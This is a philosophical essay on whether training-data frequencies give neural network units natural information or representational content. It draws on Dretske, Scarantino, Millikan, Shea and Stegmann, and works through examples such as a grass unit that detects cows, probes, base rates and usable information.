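A lawlike regularity can have exceptions. Dretske speaks of lawful regularities that are "statistical or otherwise", so a connection that holds nine times in ten can count as lawlike if something keeps the rate at nine in ten.

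### Herman's children

Dretske's 1981 book gives an example of a frequency without a law. All of Herman's children have measles, purely by coincidence, and Alice is one of his children. Although the frequency of measles among his children is 1, Dretske holds that Alice's being Herman's child does not carry the information that she has measles.

Dretske asks how probable it is that Alice has measles given only that she is Herman's child. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* warns that it is easy to mistakenly include in that condition the fact that she does have measles, which would make the probability 1.

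The example depends on the word "coincidence", because measles is contagious. If the children share a house, one of them probably infected the others, and another child living there would probably have caught it too. If they live in different cities and fell ill separately, we have no reason to expect measles in another child of Herman's. The frequency is 1 in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether there is a connection.

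Similarly, in the perfect sample, all 500 pictures that turn the grass unit on show a cow. This may be because the photographers worked in a valley where every pasture had cows, or because an editor threw out the pictures of empty pastures. Either way, the unit would still turn on for an empty pasture.

### Can an accident carry information?

Scarantino rejects the first premise, using an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman in which all the coins in Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. If you know this and then learn that a certain coin is in his pocket, you can infer that it is silver. No law connects pockets with silver, but learning where the coin is changes the probability that it is silver, which is all that Scarantino's rule requires.

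He accepts that such correlations have two limitations. If someone had put a copper coin in the pocket, it would not have turned into silver, and we can't assume that next week's coins will be silver. In his view, the pocket still carries information, but unreliably. He also allows that a theory of representation may have to require a non-accidental connection, because only reliable information is likely to produce representations.

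That concession matters for informational semantics, which aims to explain what a state is about. The example also assumes that you know what is in the pocket. Dretske remarks that he can't see how anyone could know that a pure coincidence would persist. A person could check every item in a closed set, such as a pocketful of coins or an archive of photographs, but checking the archive wouldn't cover a new photograph from someone's phone.

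Stegmann traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in the claim that a correlation allows an animal to infer one thing from another. The claim may mean that exposure to the correlation gives the animal the ability to make the inference. Accidental correlations can do that, because learning and evolution do not depend on why two things go together. Or it may mean that the correlation justifies the inference, in which case it is natural to ask why the correlation should continue. The first premise is false if the claim is about ability, but plausible if it is about justification.

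### How people select the data

The premise that the network supplies only the link from input to readout needs a small qualification. If a drone flies towards whatever activates its grass unit, the network's weights affect which pictures the drone takes next, but not whether the fields it finds contain cows.

The selection of the data matters more, because it can create a correlation where there was none. In the even mix, each of the four kinds of picture makes up a quarter of the total, so the grass unit carries no information about cows. Now suppose an editor deletes every picture with neither a cow nor grass, leaving the other three kinds in equal numbers. A cow now appears in two thirds of the pictures overall, in half of those that turn the unit on, and in all of those that leave it off. The unit's activation is now evidence against a cow, even though nothing has changed in the places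 photographed.

Developers of language models also select by deciding how much text to take from each source. Suppose a corpus combines texts by farmers with holiday blogs. Cows appear in 60% of the farming texts and mud in 50%, and each appears in 10% of the blogs. Within each source, mentions of cows and mud are independent.

| Share of farming texts in the corpus | P(mud) | P(mud given cows) |
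|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every mixture, a mention of cows raises the probability of a mention of mud, because a text that mentions cows probably comes from a farmer and farmers often write about mud. The correlation isn't a pure accident, because the two kinds of writer differed before anyone chose the mixture, but its strength depends on the share of text the developers took from each kind.

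A general formula shows which correlations a change of recipe can alter. Let wᵢ be the share of source i in the corpus, and let Pᵢ be a frequency within that source. For a condition F and a readout value t,

P(F | t) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(t) Pᵢ(F | t) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(t).

This is a weighted average of the values of P(F | t) in the separate sources, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. By changing the shares, the developers can move it anywhere in that range when the sources disagree, as they do about mud, but they can't change it when the sources all agree. Even then, a filter that works inside a source, like the editor's deletion of the bare sand, can change Pᵢ(F | t) itself.

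### Frequencies that did not last

Frequencies in records about people often change outside the dataset they came from. Höltgen and Williamson cite earlier work on models that predict income from American census data. A model trained on one year's data became less accurate with each later year, and moving a model from one state to another had unpredictable effects.

Their comparison of models trained on one year of data or on four gives a hint about which patterns last. Changing the training period altered more predictions for models that drew finer distinctions between people, even when those models were about as accurate as the coarser ones. It also altered more predictions in states with smaller data sets. We would expect this if a broad pattern, such as the higher incomes of people with more education, has a lasting cause, while many finer patterns depend on a few people who happened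 to be in the data.

One might object that the fifth premise proves too much. All the observations anyone has made, including those behind the laws of optics, form a finite set. If finite frequencies can't supply lawlike regularities, it may seem that nobody could ever have discovered one.

But the argument concerns what makes a readout informative, not what anyone can find out. A camera's pixels depended on the light reaching its lens before any test revealed that they did. Similarly, a count of photographs can be good evidence that something keeps cows on grass. The premise requires only that the count could have been the same even if nothing did, as in the case of the editor who discarded the photographs of empty pastures.

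### Regularities that hold within limits

A regularity can be useful without holding everywhere. Ruth Millikan's standard example is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets and swims along the lines of the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere these lines slope downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows them northwards reaches the deep, low-oxygen water it needs. Southern bacteria follow the lines southwards, which also takes them down. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would swim up towards the surface.

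As Stegmann reports, Millikan held in 2000 that natural signs belong to types that correlate with what they are signs of, and that there must be a reason, grounded in natural necessity, why the correlation continues over some period or from one place to another. Neither the sign nor what it indicates has to cause the other. For example, magnetic north stays aligned with oxygen-poor water throughout the hemisphere, though it does not remove the oxygen.

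Nicholas Shea turned this idea into a definition in 2007. A state R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time D,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

By this definition, the grass unit can carry information about cows. Let D be the Alpine valleys in summer. Cows eat grass, so farmers put them on pastures, and photographs with grass are more likely to contain cows than photographs without it. The same would be true of photographs that nobody took. The sixth step of the argument is still correct, because farming sustains the correlation and the count of 450 out of 500 only reflects it. But the argument gives no reason to think that the unit carries no information about cows.

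Cows eat grass, which explains why grass makes a cow more likely in the valley, but not why the probability is 0.9 instead of 0.7. The exact value depends on how many pastures are empty and how often people photograph the empty ones. A theory needs that value if it measures information in bits, but not if it requires only an increase in probability.

The answer depends on the limits of D. Stegmann uses an example about footprints to distinguish the strength of a correlation from its stability. In one forest, a certain shape of footprint raises the probability of quails by 94 percentage points. In another, pheasants leave footprints that look the same, so the increase is only 54 points. A predator that hunts quails by their footprints will do worse if it moves from the first forest to the second. A network's training data may likewise show that a correlation is strong in one place without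 showing where it weakens.

Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, offers a partial answer to what sets the limits of reliable generalisation. She holds that most of the kinds people recognise in science and daily life are real kinds, which exist before anyone classifies them, and that their boundaries determine those limits. Cows are a good candidate for a real kind because they resemble one another through common ancestry, so what a network learns about the shape of some cows should apply to others. Photographs on a farming website are not a real kind in this sense, and nothing about cows guarantees that the next one will be standing on grass.

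A related difficulty is whether an editor's policy counts as a reason for a regularity to continue. Suppose a picture agency never accepts a photograph of an empty pasture. In its archive, grass appears with cows, and the policy explains why this will continue. If such policies count, the grass unit carries information about cows whenever its inputs come from the archive. This seems right, since someone searching the archive could safely rely on the unit. Shea's phrase "natural reason" may be meant to exclude such cases, but farming is a human practice too, and it would be odd to count the farmer's habits but not the editor's policy. The important difference is that the editor's policy applies only within the archive.

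### Stegmann's objections

Stegmann finds difficulties in both accounts. Millikan required a correlation strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through learning or natural selection. On a literal reading, this makes information depend on the user's history. A correlation that no creature has yet exploited would carry no information, so organisms could discover only correlations in the world, not information that was already there. For the grass unit, that history would be its training. An identical unit built by hand would carry no information, at least until somebody began to use it.

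Stegmann's other objection concerns signals that occur without their usual condition, such as the grass unit turning on for an empty pasture. Shea accepts that these signals still belong to the type that carries the information. The unit then seems to carry the false information that there is a cow, which contradicts the common view that natural information can't be false. Millikan avoids this by saying that signals carry information about a condition only when they are connected with it in the usual way, so the unit carries none about cows when the pasture is empty. Stegmann replies that both kinds of signal belong to the same imperfectly correlated type. If only some of them carry information, then correlation isn't what makes a signal informative, even when there is a good reason for the correlation.

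Millikan later gave up the correlational account, partly because reference classes are hard to choose. Shea kept a very weak notion of correlation and added other requirements. In his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he explains that a state changes the probabilities of many conditions, and that its content depends on which of these helped to stabilise the system's behaviour.

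In one of Shea's examples, a rat in a maze is at a location with a little black dot on the floor. A cell in its brain fires, and the rat sets off along an efficient route to some food. The firing raises the probability both that the rat is at that location and that there is a dot nearby. But the rat found the food because it started from that location, and finding the food reinforced its behaviour. The dot could help explain this only if we added that a rat near a dot is likely to be at that location. Shea therefore takes the cell to represent the location.

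The same test can distinguish cows from grass in the perfect sample, where every frequency is the same for both. Training adjusted the weights to fit labels written by people who were looking for cows and would have labelled an empty pasture "no cow". So the presence of cows, not grass, made the network's answers correct and caused training to preserve them. This would make the network's final answer a representation of cows. A unit in an earlier layer could still represent grass, because for intermediate steps Shea looks instead for the conditions that together make the final condition more likely.

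Whether or not Shea's theory is right, its solution depends on a causal fact about the labelling. The training-data counts don't capture that fact, because they would have been the same if the labellers had been looking for grass.

### Regularities in written language

Many regularities in text hold for good reasons. English writers use "are" after "the cows" because that is a convention of the language, and a writer describing one cow would have used "is" instead. A readout that is on when the subject is plural therefore carries information about the verb to come, even in sentences that no one has written yet. Höltgen and Williamson concede that many languages are fairly stable, but they also warn about dialects, and some speakers do say "the cows is".

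Other regularities have physical causes. People who write that it rained all night often go on to write that the field was muddy, because rain makes fields muddy. If it had stayed dry, most of them would have written something else. This regularity depends on the weather and the writer's honesty, so it is less reliable than the grammar, but it would also hold in many texts that were never written.

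Not all of these reasons connect text to the world. The convention about verbs connects words with other words, and it holds equally in a novel and a weather report. A statement that the writer's daughter is six, however, is about the world. *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan's 2017 book, holds that sentences can carry natural information, as dark clouds can when they indicate rain. This is reasonable where people have a motive to be truthful, as in a letter to a school. In a corpus that also contains fiction, the same words appear without that motive, and the training data need not mark where one domain ends and the other begins.

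Because texts get copied, the number of times a claim appears is a poor guide to how many independent reasons there are to believe it. Suppose an encyclopedia misprints the year of a battle, and 1,000 websites copy the entry. In a corpus of these pages, the name of the battle predicts the wrong year with a frequency of 1. This regularity isn't an accident, because the websites would have given a different year if the encyclopedia had. The name of the battle therefore carries information about which year the next copy will give, but not about when the battle took place.

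A single repetition can also be better evidence of a connection than many coincidences. Scarantino reports that Millikan later based natural information on patterns that recur non-accidentally. A complex pattern may recur just once, but the more detailed it is, the less likely the recurrence is to be an accident. If the same unusual 50-word sentence appears in only two documents, one writer almost certainly copied the other or both copied a third.

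### What training does with a coincidence

Another reply is that training frequencies can't be mere counts, because they shaped the weights. The grass unit has its present form because grass and cows occurred together in the data, and we can trace how this happened through the arithmetic.

Suppose a network outputs a probability q that there is a cow whenever the grass unit is on, and has nothing else to go on. Training usually penalises it by −ln q for each picture with a cow and by −ln(1 − q) for each picture without one. For the 500 pictures in the training mix that turn the unit on, the total penalty is

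L(q) = −450 ln q − 50 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest where 450/q = 50/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. The calculation uses only the two counts, 450 and 50, so it would give the same result whether farmers put the cows on grass or an editor chose the pictures by tossing a coin.

Animals learn from bare frequencies in much the same way. Stegmann describes experiments by psychologist Robert Rescorla, who exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When shocks followed 40% of the tones and never came without one, the rats learned the association as strongly as the experiment could measure. When shocks followed only 20% of the tones, and still never came without one, they learned it almost as well. When a shock was 20% likely with or without a tone, they hardly learned it.

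Rats can also learn a connection that doesn't exist. Stegmann cites work from 1964 in which rats ate a food and then became ill from exposure to X-rays. They avoided the food afterwards, although it had done them no harm. The coincidence fully explains the aversion, but it doesn't follow that the taste of the food carries the information that illness is coming. The taste doesn't carry that information on any account that requires more than an accidental connection.

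Stegmann's analysis keeps these two matters apart. He explains an animal's response by its disposition, and he explains the disposition partly by the fact that one event used to raise the probability of another. This explanation remains correct even if the connection has since ended. A rat that has learned to expect food from a smell will keep expecting it for some time after the food stops coming, but the expectation gradually fades. A network's learned response doesn't fade once its weights are fixed. If farmers moved all their cows indoors, the grass unit would still contribute to the answer "cow" until somebody retrained the network.

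Regularities in the data can also fail to produce a readout. After a rat has learned that a noise predicts a shock, an experimenter can present the noise and a light together before each shock. The rat doesn't learn to expect a shock from the light alone, an effect psychologists call blocking. Something similar can happen in a network trained on the perfect sample. With the penalty above, the push that a cow picture gives to the network's score is proportional to 1 − q. Once the grass unit has raised q to 0.99, the push is a hundredth of its maximum, so little remains to make the network learn the shape of a cow, even though shape would be the more dependable sign on a beach.

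Training frequencies help explain why a readout exists, but a network can learn a readout from a coincidence in its training data and fail to learn one from a lawful connection in the same data. The origin of a readout is therefore not enough to show whether it is informative.

### Comparing environments

A more promising sign of lawfulness is that a frequency stays the same across times and places. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet was struck that the same crimes recurred at similar rates each year, and he set out to find the laws that govern society. To explain the regularity, he introduced the "average man", a figure with the average of every human attribute in a country.

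Höltgen and Williamson think he inferred too much. They point out that most ways of cutting a long list of cases in half leave roughly the same share of a given outcome in each half. If 200 of 2,000 people commit a crime, then in about 95% of the possible divisions into two groups of 1,000, each group contains between 87 and 113 of the offenders. This follows from counting and needs no law of society. But it doesn't explain why the division into calendar years should be one of the even ones. If the shares stay level year after year, it is probably because whatever leads people to commit crimes is not changing much, which is a modest sort of regularity.

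Machine-learning researchers have turned the idea into a method called invariant risk minimisation. They divide the training data into environments, such as pictures from different countries, and look for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. In symbols, if Φ is the feature and Pₑ is the frequency within environment e, then with the penalty used above this means that

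Pₑ(cow | Φ = v)

has the same value in every environment, for each value v that the feature takes there.

Suppose half the pictures in each of two environments show a cow. Judging by the grass unit is right for 90% of the pictures in one environment and 80% in the other. A second unit, which responds to horns, is right 75% of the time in both, because some cows have no horns and some other animals do. With equal numbers of pictures pooled from each environment, grass is right 85% of the time and horns 75%, so ordinary training will rely heavily on grass. The invariance test rejects grass and keeps horns. In the reversed mix, grass would be right only 10% of the time, while horns would still be right 75% of the time if their accuracy stayed the same.

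A readout that passes this test had a real chance of failing, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much the environments differ. Ten environments that share a selection policy provide little more evidence than one. For example, if picture agencies in ten countries all reject pictures of empty pastures, the grass unit will predict cows perfectly in all ten environments and pass.

Unstable connections can also cancel out. For example, a readout might be on when a picture shows grass or a fence, but not both. The table gives the number of pictures turning it on that show cows.

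| Environment | Grass, no fence | Fence, no grass | All pictures that turn it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Scotland | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Ireland | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 100 |

If we use only the Swiss and Scottish pictures, the readout looks perfectly stable, provided that the share of cows when the readout is off is also the same in both. The Irish pictures show that it isn't stable. Each new environment adds an equation that a combination of unstable cues would have to satisfy to look stable. A large network can combine a great many cues, so it may take a great many environments to rule such combinations out.

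The test can also err by rejecting a lawful connection. On Shannon's noisy line, the probability that a received 1 had been sent as a 1 fell sharply when 1s became rare, although the line had not changed. The invariance test uses this inverse probability, so it would reject the line.

It therefore makes sense to compare the forward probabilities too. On the noisy line, they stay the same however common 1s are, as one would expect if a single mechanism connects source and signal. The grass unit is unstable on this comparison too, since P(on | cow) differs from mix to mix. Half the pictures in every mix show a cow, so the frequency of cows can't explain the instability.

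Researchers can also create environments, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they tested CLIP on objects placed against different backgrounds. Edited pictures are a more severe test because they separate features that would appear together in any natural collection. But they don't show how often those features appear separately in the photographs people take, and a correlation that fails under editing may still hold, for a reason, in every Alpine valley.

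### How much a count is worth as evidence

Frequencies can be strong evidence against chance. If grass appeared with a cow only 90% of the time, and the 500 pictures that turn the unit on were independent of one another, the probability that all 500 would show a cow is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²². Since all 500 do show a cow, something other than chance must have kept pictures of grass without cows out of the sample.

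Training-data frequencies are weaker evidence that a connection has no exceptions. Under the same assumptions, 500 pictures without an exception are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an exception rate of up to about 0.6%. Dretske's strict rule allows no exceptions among the possible cases, and no finite count could confirm that there are none. If the 500 pictures are frames from one video of one herd, they are not independent and support a general claim about pastures little more than a single picture would.

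The counts also don't show why every picture has a cow in it. All 500 pictures would show a cow if every pasture in the valley had cows on it, or if an editor had deleted the pictures of empty pastures. The count therefore favours neither explanation, and another 5,000 pictures from the same source would not help. To choose between them, somebody has to find out how the pictures were selected, or examine pictures that someone else collected for a different purpose. If every pasture has cows, the grass unit should still indicate them in next summer's photographs of the same pastures, but if the editor is responsible, we can rely on the unit only for pictures that the editor has already sorted.

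## Probabilities relative to an observer or a decoder

Someone who knows that an editor deletes every picture of an empty pasture can safely use the grass unit to find cows in that editor's archive, but a person who knows only that half of all grassy pictures show a cow can't draw the same conclusion from the same unit and picture. Perhaps no single distribution is correct, and the probabilities depend on who or what is reading the unit.

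### What the receiver already knows

Dretske's definition already partly allows for this, because it includes k, the receiver's knowledge of the possibilities at the source. In his chess example, a player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the opponent's own pieces block all but one of the other squares it could have moved to, she also gets the information that it is on the remaining one. A player who doesn't know this learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

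The amount of information depends on k too. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, quotes Dretske's figures for the game with a nut under one of four shells. The original players know that the first two shells are empty, so finding the third empty reduces two possibilities to one and provides 1 bit. For the newcomer, it reduces four possibilities to three and provides only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

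Cohen and Meskin object that this makes Dretske's theory circular. He wants to explain knowledge as belief caused by information, but his definition of information mentions what the receiver knows. Dretske had made the same complaint about Kenneth Sayre's earlier account of recognition. Cohen and Meskin count it as an advantage that their counterfactual theory doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Demir replies that this is no real advantage over the probabilistic theory.

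Dretske answered that we can remove k by applying the definition again. Scarantino remarks that he knows of nobody who has worked out the details, but the shell game suggests how it might go. The players know that the first shell is empty because they lifted it. That earlier signal carried this information for anyone, whatever they knew about the other shells. The same goes for the second shell. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests replacing k with such earlier signals. The information that the nut is under the fourth shell then comes from all three empty shells together. They provide 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit in turn, which add up to the 2 bits needed to pick one shell out of four.

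The players also know that there is a nut under one of the shells, perhaps because they watched someone put it there. We can treat that knowledge as information from another signal, then ask what prior knowledge that information depended on, and so on. Dretske expected this process to end eventually at information that doesn't depend on any prior knowledge.

If that works, it answers the charge of circularity, because the definition no longer mentions a knower. But the figure of 2 bits depends on the nut being equally likely to be under any of the four shells before anyone lifted one. Even the strict rule, which ignores how likely the possibilities are, needs a list of them. So without k, the definition again needs an objective starting distribution, or at least an objective support.

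### Chater's idealisations

Chater thinks that k doesn't belong in the definition, which can stay the same for everyone. To apply information theory, we first have to choose an idealisation, which is a list of possible states and their probabilities. The appropriate list depends on what the observer knows. The original players should use a list of two positions for the nut, and the newcomer, who knows less, should use a list of four.

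We need to choose an idealisation even when there is no observer. For example, we can treat a voltmeter as always right when it is working, or as right 95% of the time because it sometimes fails. Chater also describes a speaker who tells the truth about a coin half the time and lies the other half, and who has decided to be truthful on this occasion. Given that decision, "heads" makes heads certain. If we count both moods, it leaves the probability at 0.5. (Chater gives 0.75, which would be correct if the speaker called at random half the time instead of lying.)

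Chater thinks that information depends on the idealisation we choose, unlike a coin's mass, which is the same whether we treat the coin as a point or as a disc. This is because he thinks there is no one true idealisation that all the others approximate. He argues for this indirectly, by trying to show that assuming there is one causes problems throughout Dretske's theory. The difficulty of finding a single distribution for the grass unit supports his view, but doesn't prove that none exists.

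### Scarantino's background data

Scarantino replaces the receiver's knowledge with background data, d, a set of propositions that may be known or hypothetical. He also drops Dretske's demands that a law connect the signal with the condition and that information exist independently of any possible interpreter.

He measures the information that a signal r carries about s's being F by

log₂ [P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d)].

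The result is positive if the signal raises the probability, negative if it lowers it, and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose the grass unit is on for a certain picture, and we have two sets of background data, one with the proportions of the training mix and the other with those of the reversed mix.

| Background data | P(cow) before | P(cow given on) | Information about there being a cow | Information about there being no cow |
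|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |
| Reversed mix | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.32 bits | 0.85 bits |

Averaging the two amounts in the first row, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.53 bits. This is the unit's contribution to the average when it is on, and it agrees with the mutual information calculated earlier. If a third body of data contains the training mix and the picture's label, "cow", the probability of a cow is 1 with or without the unit, so the unit carries 0 bits about there being one.

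Scarantino holds that the full content of a signal includes both the changes it makes to the probabilities of conditions and the final probabilities. The changes alone don't show how likely each condition now is, but without them we couldn't tell whether the signal made any difference.

Unlike Millikan, Scarantino doesn't require the condition to be present. He objects to her requirement with the example of a patient who has a fever. Without the fever, measles and flu would each have a probability of 0.1. The fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99, but that of flu to only 0.1001. If the patient in fact has flu, Millikan's requirement implies that the fever carries information about flu and none about measles. Scarantino thinks this is wrong, since a doctor could learn almost nothing about flu from the fever.

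The account also applies to events that happen only once. If Suzy's mitten is lying on the path to the side door, that makes it more reasonable to believe she is home from school, even if she has never dropped a mitten there before. Scarantino can accept this because he doesn't read the probabilities as frequencies. He takes them to be either degrees of support between propositions or the degrees of belief that are rational given the evidence. In both cases, he holds, the signal and the background data determine the probability, whatever anyone thinks.

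That is easy to accept when the data include the proportions of a mix, but harder when they include only the fact that some pictures show cows and some show grass. If rational people could give different answers, the value would depend on the person as well as the data. Treating the four kinds of picture as equally likely gives 0 bits, but dividing the pictures differently gives another answer, as it does with effective information.

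### Probes and base rates

Researchers often train a probe, like the lie detector described earlier, to learn what a language model's activations indicate. Suppose a probe flags 95% of the inputs that have some property (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

On a test set in which half the inputs have the property, 95% of the probe's flags are correct. If only 1% of inputs have it in ordinary use, there are 495 false flags for every 95 correct ones, so the probability that a flagged input has the property is 95/590, or about 0.16. To raise this to 0.95 at the same sensitivity, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 inputs without the property.

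Whether the probe is more informative in ordinary use than on the balanced test set depends on how we measure information, and both measures here depend on the base rate. By Scarantino's formula, the flag carries log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.93 bits, about the property on the balanced test set and log₂(0.161/0.01), or 4.0 bits, in ordinary use, where it makes a rare property 16 times as probable. But the mutual information, which averages over all inputs, falls from 0.71 bits to 0.04, because in ordinary use there is little uncertainty to reduce and flags are uncommon.

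The probe also contains a base rate. A common kind of probe calculates a weighted sum of the activation, adds a constant to get the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and converts these into a probability, p. If the property becomes rarer but the inputs with and without it otherwise stay the same, the correct adjustment is to change only the constant. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% means adding ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, to the constant. This lowers an output of 0.95 to 0.16, because its log-odds fall from 2.94 to −1.65. A probe trained on balanced data therefore has the 50% base rate built into its constant, even if a researcher later reports its outputs as facts about the model.

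### What a decoder can use

A full activation normally identifies its input, so it has as much mutual information with any property as the input has. Probes still do better on some layers than on others. Usable information, a measure that Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, explains this difference because it depends on which decoders, or ways of reading the activation, are available.

Let V be a family of decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f takes an activation T and assigns a probability to each possible value of a property Y. Then

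H_V(Y | T) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | T) that any f in V can achieve,

H_V(Y) = the lowest average that V can achieve without seeing T, and

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be less.

Suppose one unit is on when a picture shows grass and another is on when it shows a fence, and all four combinations are equally likely. Let Y be whether the picture shows exactly one of the two. The two units together determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, so if adding grass raises the sum when there is no fence, it also raises it when there is one, although the answer should then change from "yes" to "no". The probe's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 every time, so the information usable to the probe is 0.

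Suppose the next layer computes grass minus fence and fence minus grass, turning any negative result into 0. The sum of these two numbers is 1 if the picture shows exactly one of the two things and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on this layer can get as close as we like to certainty, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing can increase usable information by putting information that is already present into a form the decoder can read, but it can never increase mutual information.

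This is close to Chater's 1989 description of information processing as turning information from an unusable form into a usable one. He also recounts that psychologists lost interest in Shannon's measures partly because those measures did not depend on the person. People who know a script, for instance, process its letters very differently from people who see only lines and curves.

Even with a chosen decoder, we still need a distribution over inputs, because both averages in the definition are taken over inputs. Suppose that grass and a fence never appear together, and that the other three combinations are equally likely. A linear probe on the original two units now works perfectly, because it only has to detect whether either unit is on. The usable information rises from 0 to 0.92 bits, although the units and the family of decoders are the same.

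Marc Finzi and colleagues (2026) measure information relative to an observer's computing power. They consider programs that can assign probabilities to data within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average length of the data encoded with it. The length of the chosen program, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can learn. The average length of the encoded data measures how much still looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has very little epiplexity and high apparent randomness, although a short program produced it and an observer with unlimited time could find the pattern.

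Epiplexity helps explain why a deterministic computation can produce data worth learning from, which Shannon's theory makes hard to see. It doesn't explain what a unit represents, because it measures how much structure the data has, not whether the unit is connected with cows or anything else. The observer is defined only by a limit on computing time, which has the appeal of being impersonal, but someone still has to set that limit and specify the distribution of the data.

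### Three tests for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that part of a language model represents a property only if it meets three conditions. Its activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can check. The model must use that information to perform its task, which researchers can check by removing the information and seeing whether performance drops. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that changing them to indicate the wrong value makes the model behave as if that value were correct.

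The second and third tests clearly improve on probing alone, since a probe may find something that the model does not use. But they also presuppose a distribution. Consider a network that answers "cow" exactly when the grass unit is on. If we disconnect the unit, the network gives the same answer to every picture and is right half the time in all four mixes. In the training mix, this lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%, so the network seems to use the unit's information about cows. In the even mix, disconnecting the unit does not change the accuracy, and in the reversed mix it raises the accuracy from 10% to 50%. The network uses the unit in the same way each time, but whether this helps its accuracy depends on the mix.

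The third test makes sense only once we have decided which property to test for. If an empty pasture turns the unit on and the network answers "cow", the unit has misrepresented the picture if it represents cows, but not if it represents grass. The first test could help us choose between the two, but its result also depends on the mix, and in the perfect sample grass and cows do equally well.

### Whether relativity is a problem

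Charles Rathkopf asked in 2017 whether the amounts of information that neurophysiologists measure in single neurons are objective. An experimenter presents a set of stimuli and records how the neuron responds, so the measured amount depends partly on which stimuli are used. Rathkopf argued that these quantities are relative in a way that distinguishes them from the kinds of information philosophers usually discuss, but are still robustly objective in some cases.

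A quantity can be relative and still be scientific. Scarantino quotes Dretske's 1988 remark that a person's weight isn't subjective merely because it is less on the moon than on the earth. Scarantino adds that a car's speed is relative to an observer, and that a tree is climbable relative to a squirrel. Similarly, it can be a fact that the grass unit makes a cow more probable relative to the training mix.

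But in these examples, something physical usually determines what the quantity is relative to. A person on the moon is in the moon's gravity, regardless of which gravity anyone chooses to consider, but a picture doesn't come with one set of background data. If the data include the fact that Ruth photographs grass on Tuesdays and sand on every other day, then the unit carries information about the day of the week. With suitable data, it carries information about almost anything. A theory of what the unit is about therefore needs a reason for using some data rather than others.

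Scarantino advises looking at the data available to the organism that uses the signal. This makes sense for explaining how a monkey reacts to an alarm call, but it raises the problem of circularity again for anyone hoping to explain thought in terms of information, because having data available sounds very much like knowing something. Scarantino accepts that he cannot explain knowledge in terms of information that is independent of minds, and argues that no theory could do so while preserving the link between information and what a receiver can learn.

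A naturalistic theory of content can allow probabilities to be relative to an observer or a decoder, as long as we can say what they are relative to without mentioning contents or purposes. A decoder inside the network might meet this condition.

### The network's own later layers

The layers after the grass unit use its activation, and their stored weights determine which differences in that activation have any effect. We therefore don't have to choose between a linear probe and a more powerful one. Once we specify which differences in the output matter, the weights also determine how finely to divide the activations.

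The later layers may seem to contain a distribution because, once fitted to the training mix with the logarithmic penalty described earlier, they will output a probability of 0.9 for a cow when the unit is on and 0.1 when it is off. These probabilities are the frequencies in the training data, now stored in the weights.

But the two numbers don't determine a whole distribution. They fit the training mix, in which half the pictures show grass and half show cows, but they fit equally well with a mix in which an eighth show grass and a fifth show cows. The unit's mutual information with cows is 0.53 bits in the first mix and 0.25 bits in the second. The two numbers also depend on the training method. If the developers had counted each mistake about a picture with a cow twice, a common adjustment when one kind of example is rare, the output for grass would have been 900/950, or about 0.95, even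 with the same pictures.

A more serious problem appears when the inputs change. Suppose we keep the later layers fixed and measure how much they reduce the average penalty compared with always giving a probability of 0.5.

| Mix | Mutual information between unit and cows | Reduction in penalty with the network's own later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Even mix | 0 bits | −0.74 bits |
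| Reversed mix | 0.53 bits | −2.00 bits |
| Perfect sample | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |

The decoder is the same in every row, and only the distribution changes. In the reversed mix, an observer could learn as much from the unit as in the training mix, but the network's own later layers do much worse than a constant guess. If we defined the probability of a cow as the later layers' output, that output would be right by definition. To call the output of 0.9 a mistake, we need a probability that is defined independently of the later layers.

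The relevant population could come from the network's history. Scarantino reports that Millikan suggested in 2013 that this population consists of the samples that the animal or species using a sign has encountered. She had argued that without such a restriction, a bacterium belongs to endless populations, including all the bacteria in a star-shaped patch of ocean drawn around it. For the grass unit, the samples would be the training pictures, since they shaped the layers that read it. The probability of a cow would then be 0.9 because of what happened in training, and the network could still be wrong about a new picture.

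This is probably the best way to fix both the decoder and the distribution without an outside observer. But it makes every coincidence in the training set part of what the unit indicates, and we would still have to choose which stages of training count. It also works only for conditions that training pushed the later layers to track. For example, the image network's developers compared its answers with labels for cows. But when a language model learns to predict text, its training compares each prediction only with the next token, not with facts such as whether the woman who typed that her daughter is six really has a daughter.
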